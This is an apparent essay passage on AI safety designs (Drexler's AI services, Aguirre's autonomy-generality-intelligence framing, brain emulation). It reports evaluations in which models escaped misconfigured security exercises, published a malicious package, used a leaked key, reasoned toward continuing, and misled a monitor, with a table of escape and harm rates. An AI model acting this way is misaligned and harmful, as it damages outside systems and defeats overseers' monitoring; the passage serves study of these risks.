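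In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines narrow AI partly by how predictable its range of behavior is. No person can predict a top chess program's moves, but the program will only play chess. People can't fully predict even what sorts of things a general-purpose model will do. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text accurately, and it developed abilities they had neither planned nor expected.

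### Many services instead of one agent

Narrow systems could replace a general one only if together they could do everything people want from it. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks they could. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a particular task for a user or for another service. The collection becomes general because some services develop new ones. When a user asks for something new, these services interpret the request, design, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. None of this requires a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

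Drexler's proposal limits what a system does without limiting what it knows. His main example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces a translation, and is then finished with the task. Knowing a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry would help it translate better, but would give it no reason to do anything else.

Drexler also wants developers to keep learning separate from use. One system trains the translator, and users get a finished product that no longer changes, so they use the same version that people tested. On this view, the fixed weights that prevent language models from learning during use are an advantage. A system that met Pennachin and Goertzel's definition of general intelligence would keep learning after release, so testers would have to keep re-examining it.

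Developers could also restrict the information a service receives, wipe its memory after each task, and have independently built services check one another's work. A service that always gives the same output for the same input can't bargain with the services that check it, so Drexler thinks developers could prevent collusion.

Drexler accepts the objection that somebody will join the services together into an agent, writing that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects people to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, and worries that agent-like behaviour could also arise by accident when services interact. Testing each service separately would not reveal such behaviour, and there are many combinations to test. A hundred services form 4,950 pairs and 10²⁰ possible chains of ten calls.

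Incentives are a harder problem for Drexler's proposal. In 2019 he argued that agents would offer little that services could not, and that building one agent with every ability would be more difficult than building the services. Language models have largely refuted the claim about difficulty, since applying one to a new task often takes only a new prompt. A company can still offer such a model as a set of bounded services, with no memory between requests and no access to tools. But many customers want an agent that works alone for hours, and a firm or an army in a hurry will be tempted to remove the pauses for human review.

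Dividing the work among services also creates a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure it is safe, but services weak enough to check easily may not be able to compete with a single strong agent, even when combined.

Being narrow doesn't guarantee safety. A narrow system can do well in testing by using a shortcut and then fail in use, as happened with the pneumonia detectors. A narrow scope limits the kind of harm a system can do but not the amount. If a screening tool caused doctors to miss one extra cancer per thousand women, it would harm a thousand women in every million, and the screening programme might not find out for two years.

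### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre redefines the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from having all three at a high level. A highly capable chess program lacks generality, and a general chatbot that needs constant supervision lacks autonomy. Aguirre would keep both kinds of system rather than go back to narrow AI. He would also combine narrow systems with general ones of roughly human ability into what he calls Tool AI, provided people can guarantee control over the result.

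To stop companies from combining all three, Aguirre wants governments to track the computing power used for AI and set hard limits on how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Developers who did so anyway would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. Makers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability.

This proposal fits current AI better than Drexler's because it allows for a general model that people closely control. But users can easily add autonomy later by connecting the model to tools and no longer approving each step. Limits on computing power may also go out of date quickly. In March 2025, Aguirre estimated that training leading models took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶, though they can do far more than the earlier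 models. A limit based on the models of early 2025 would therefore have done little to restrict those of 2026.

Aguirre also claims that AI well beyond human ability would be inherently uncontrollable. That is still a prediction, but we now have some evidence about models that combine his three properties to a lesser degree.

### Models that left their test environment

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. Each happened during a security exercise in which a model had to find secret information on a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercise and left internet access open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

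Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then corrected this mistake and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic also reran parts of this record with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.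 Fresh copies of the model that were given the same evidence without the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. But its checks before release had not warned of misbehaviour this serious, partly because it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. One of its monitoring programs would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's explanation of its actions had misled the program, which flagged about half of them when the model's written reasoning was removed.

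Anthropic then built simulated tests based on the incidents. In one, the models faced an exercise they could solve only by going outside the permitted area. In another, they had coding tasks they could not finish without probing the limits of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
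| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the other runs. A good score in one kind of situation is therefore a poor predictor of behaviour in another. The figures are hard to apply to real use because Anthropic's testing program was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Models also did severe harm only after describing the situation as fake in some way, and the test situations were in fact fake.

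A general model can detect clues that it is being tested and behave differently, so the test no longer shows its ordinary behaviour. This problem hardly arises for a tumour detector, because a scan held back for testing looks just like one from next week's patients.

### A safety argument with eight claims

Anthropic can't sum up the safety of a general model in one error rate, so it makes a long argument instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes of several other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may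 recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they base this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards or training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

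Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. If the reviewers are right about why the risk is low, the risk will rise as models improve unless control over them improves too.

### Was generality the cause?

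Every model that Anthropic tested was general, yet the rate of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82%. Generality alone can't explain a difference that large, so the incidents don't show that it makes a system reckless.

Training probably explains more of it. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of another incident, which involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 trained in settings that encourage cheating for reward did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic also gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more practice at accepting failure when a task has no legitimate solution. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Anthropic had left such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because employees found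 the version without them more usable. It now considers that a mistake, but has not found a single root cause.

Mythos 5 did need its generality to publish its package, because it had to find an email provider, register an account, write software and use what came back. A pneumonia detector also exploits flaws in its training, but the most it can do is give a wrong probability. Access and autonomy also mattered, since the models could reach the internet and nobody approved their steps. Such access is sometimes given on purpose rather than through a wrong setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

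Broad knowledge can also help a system stop. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, and when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A simple attack program contains no knowledge of companies or authorisation. In 1988 the Morris worm, a small program that only copied itself between computers, disabled thousands of machines because its author had misjudged how fast it would spread.

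A direct test would compare two agents with the same tools and the same skill at security exercises, one built on a general model and the other trained only on those exercises. If both broke out equally often when the exercise had no permitted solution, the cause would be the training and the access. The specialist might well do worse, since it would know less about the people it could harm.

### A familiar mind in an unfamiliar position

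An emulated human would be as general as a person, so nobody could confine it to a testable range of inputs. Supporters hope that people could trust it for the reasons they trust one another. It would start with human values and a psychology that people have long experience of judging, and its makers could copy somebody with a long record of honesty. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues point out that humans cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore safely and cooperate, and they look to neuroscience for ways to give AI the same qualities. Most of their proposals borrow from the brain or use data from it without copying a person.

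Trust in an emulation depends on how faithful the copy is. Some people with damage to the front of the brain keep their intelligence but lose much of their self-control. An emulation with a similar fault could pass every test of ability but lack the character its makers chose.

A perfect copy of a human brain would still live in conditions that no human has experienced. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, more than seven years would pass for it between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, while its supervisors were away. Its owner could also make a thousand copies, but they would be poor checks on each other because they would share the original's blind spots, and an argument that corrupted one would probably corrupt the rest.

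In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that emulation would be safer if it came early, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. They think open research would make the technology safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is unavoidable. They tentatively favour open methods. An emulation's size would give it a little protection against theft. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of one human brain that captures single neurons' pulses would need 10⁴ terabytes, which would take about nine days to copy over a link of 100 gigabits per second.

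An emulation would also be hard to inspect. Its makers could record every simulated neuron and still not know which activity amounted to a plan to deceive them. Trained networks have the same problem. But software is much easier to test than a human employee, because its makers can save and restart it. They could put an emulation in the same situation a hundred times, changing one piece of evidence each time, as Anthropic did with its models.

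If the emulation is conscious, those hundred runs may be a hundred experiences that nobody agreed to have, and ending each run might be like killing someone. The problem would arise with emulated animals, long before anyone emulated a human. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes to judge their treatment by analogy with real ones. On that principle, researchers who would not cause a living mouse severe pain should not simulate it in an emulated mouse. This would rule out some harmless experiments if the emulation feels nothing, but ignoring real pain could cause a great deal of suffering, because emulations are easy to copy. Faulty early versions are a particular worry, because they might be in distress without showing it in a way that an observer would recognise.

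Some opponents of emulation research fear that it will never produce an emulated person, but that developers could use what scientists learn about the brain to build a powerful system without human values. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, a Carboncopies workshop summary, reports that Sandberg and Randal Koene, another advocate of emulation, discussed this risk. They concluded that the research may not help AI developers much, because copying a brain doesn't necessarily require understanding its algorithms.

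That argument is convincing for scanners and wiring maps but less so for the rest of the work. AI developers would find the brain's learning rules very useful and could use them without copying anyone's character.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that emulations might not remain the most advanced kind of AI for long but may help people build safe AI. Trustworthy emulated researchers could, for example, do years of safety work in a few days, though less careful ones could build something dangerous just as quickly. The plan requires emulations to arrive before other powerful AI, but trained models with broad abilities already exist, and nobody has emulated even a worm to a high standard.
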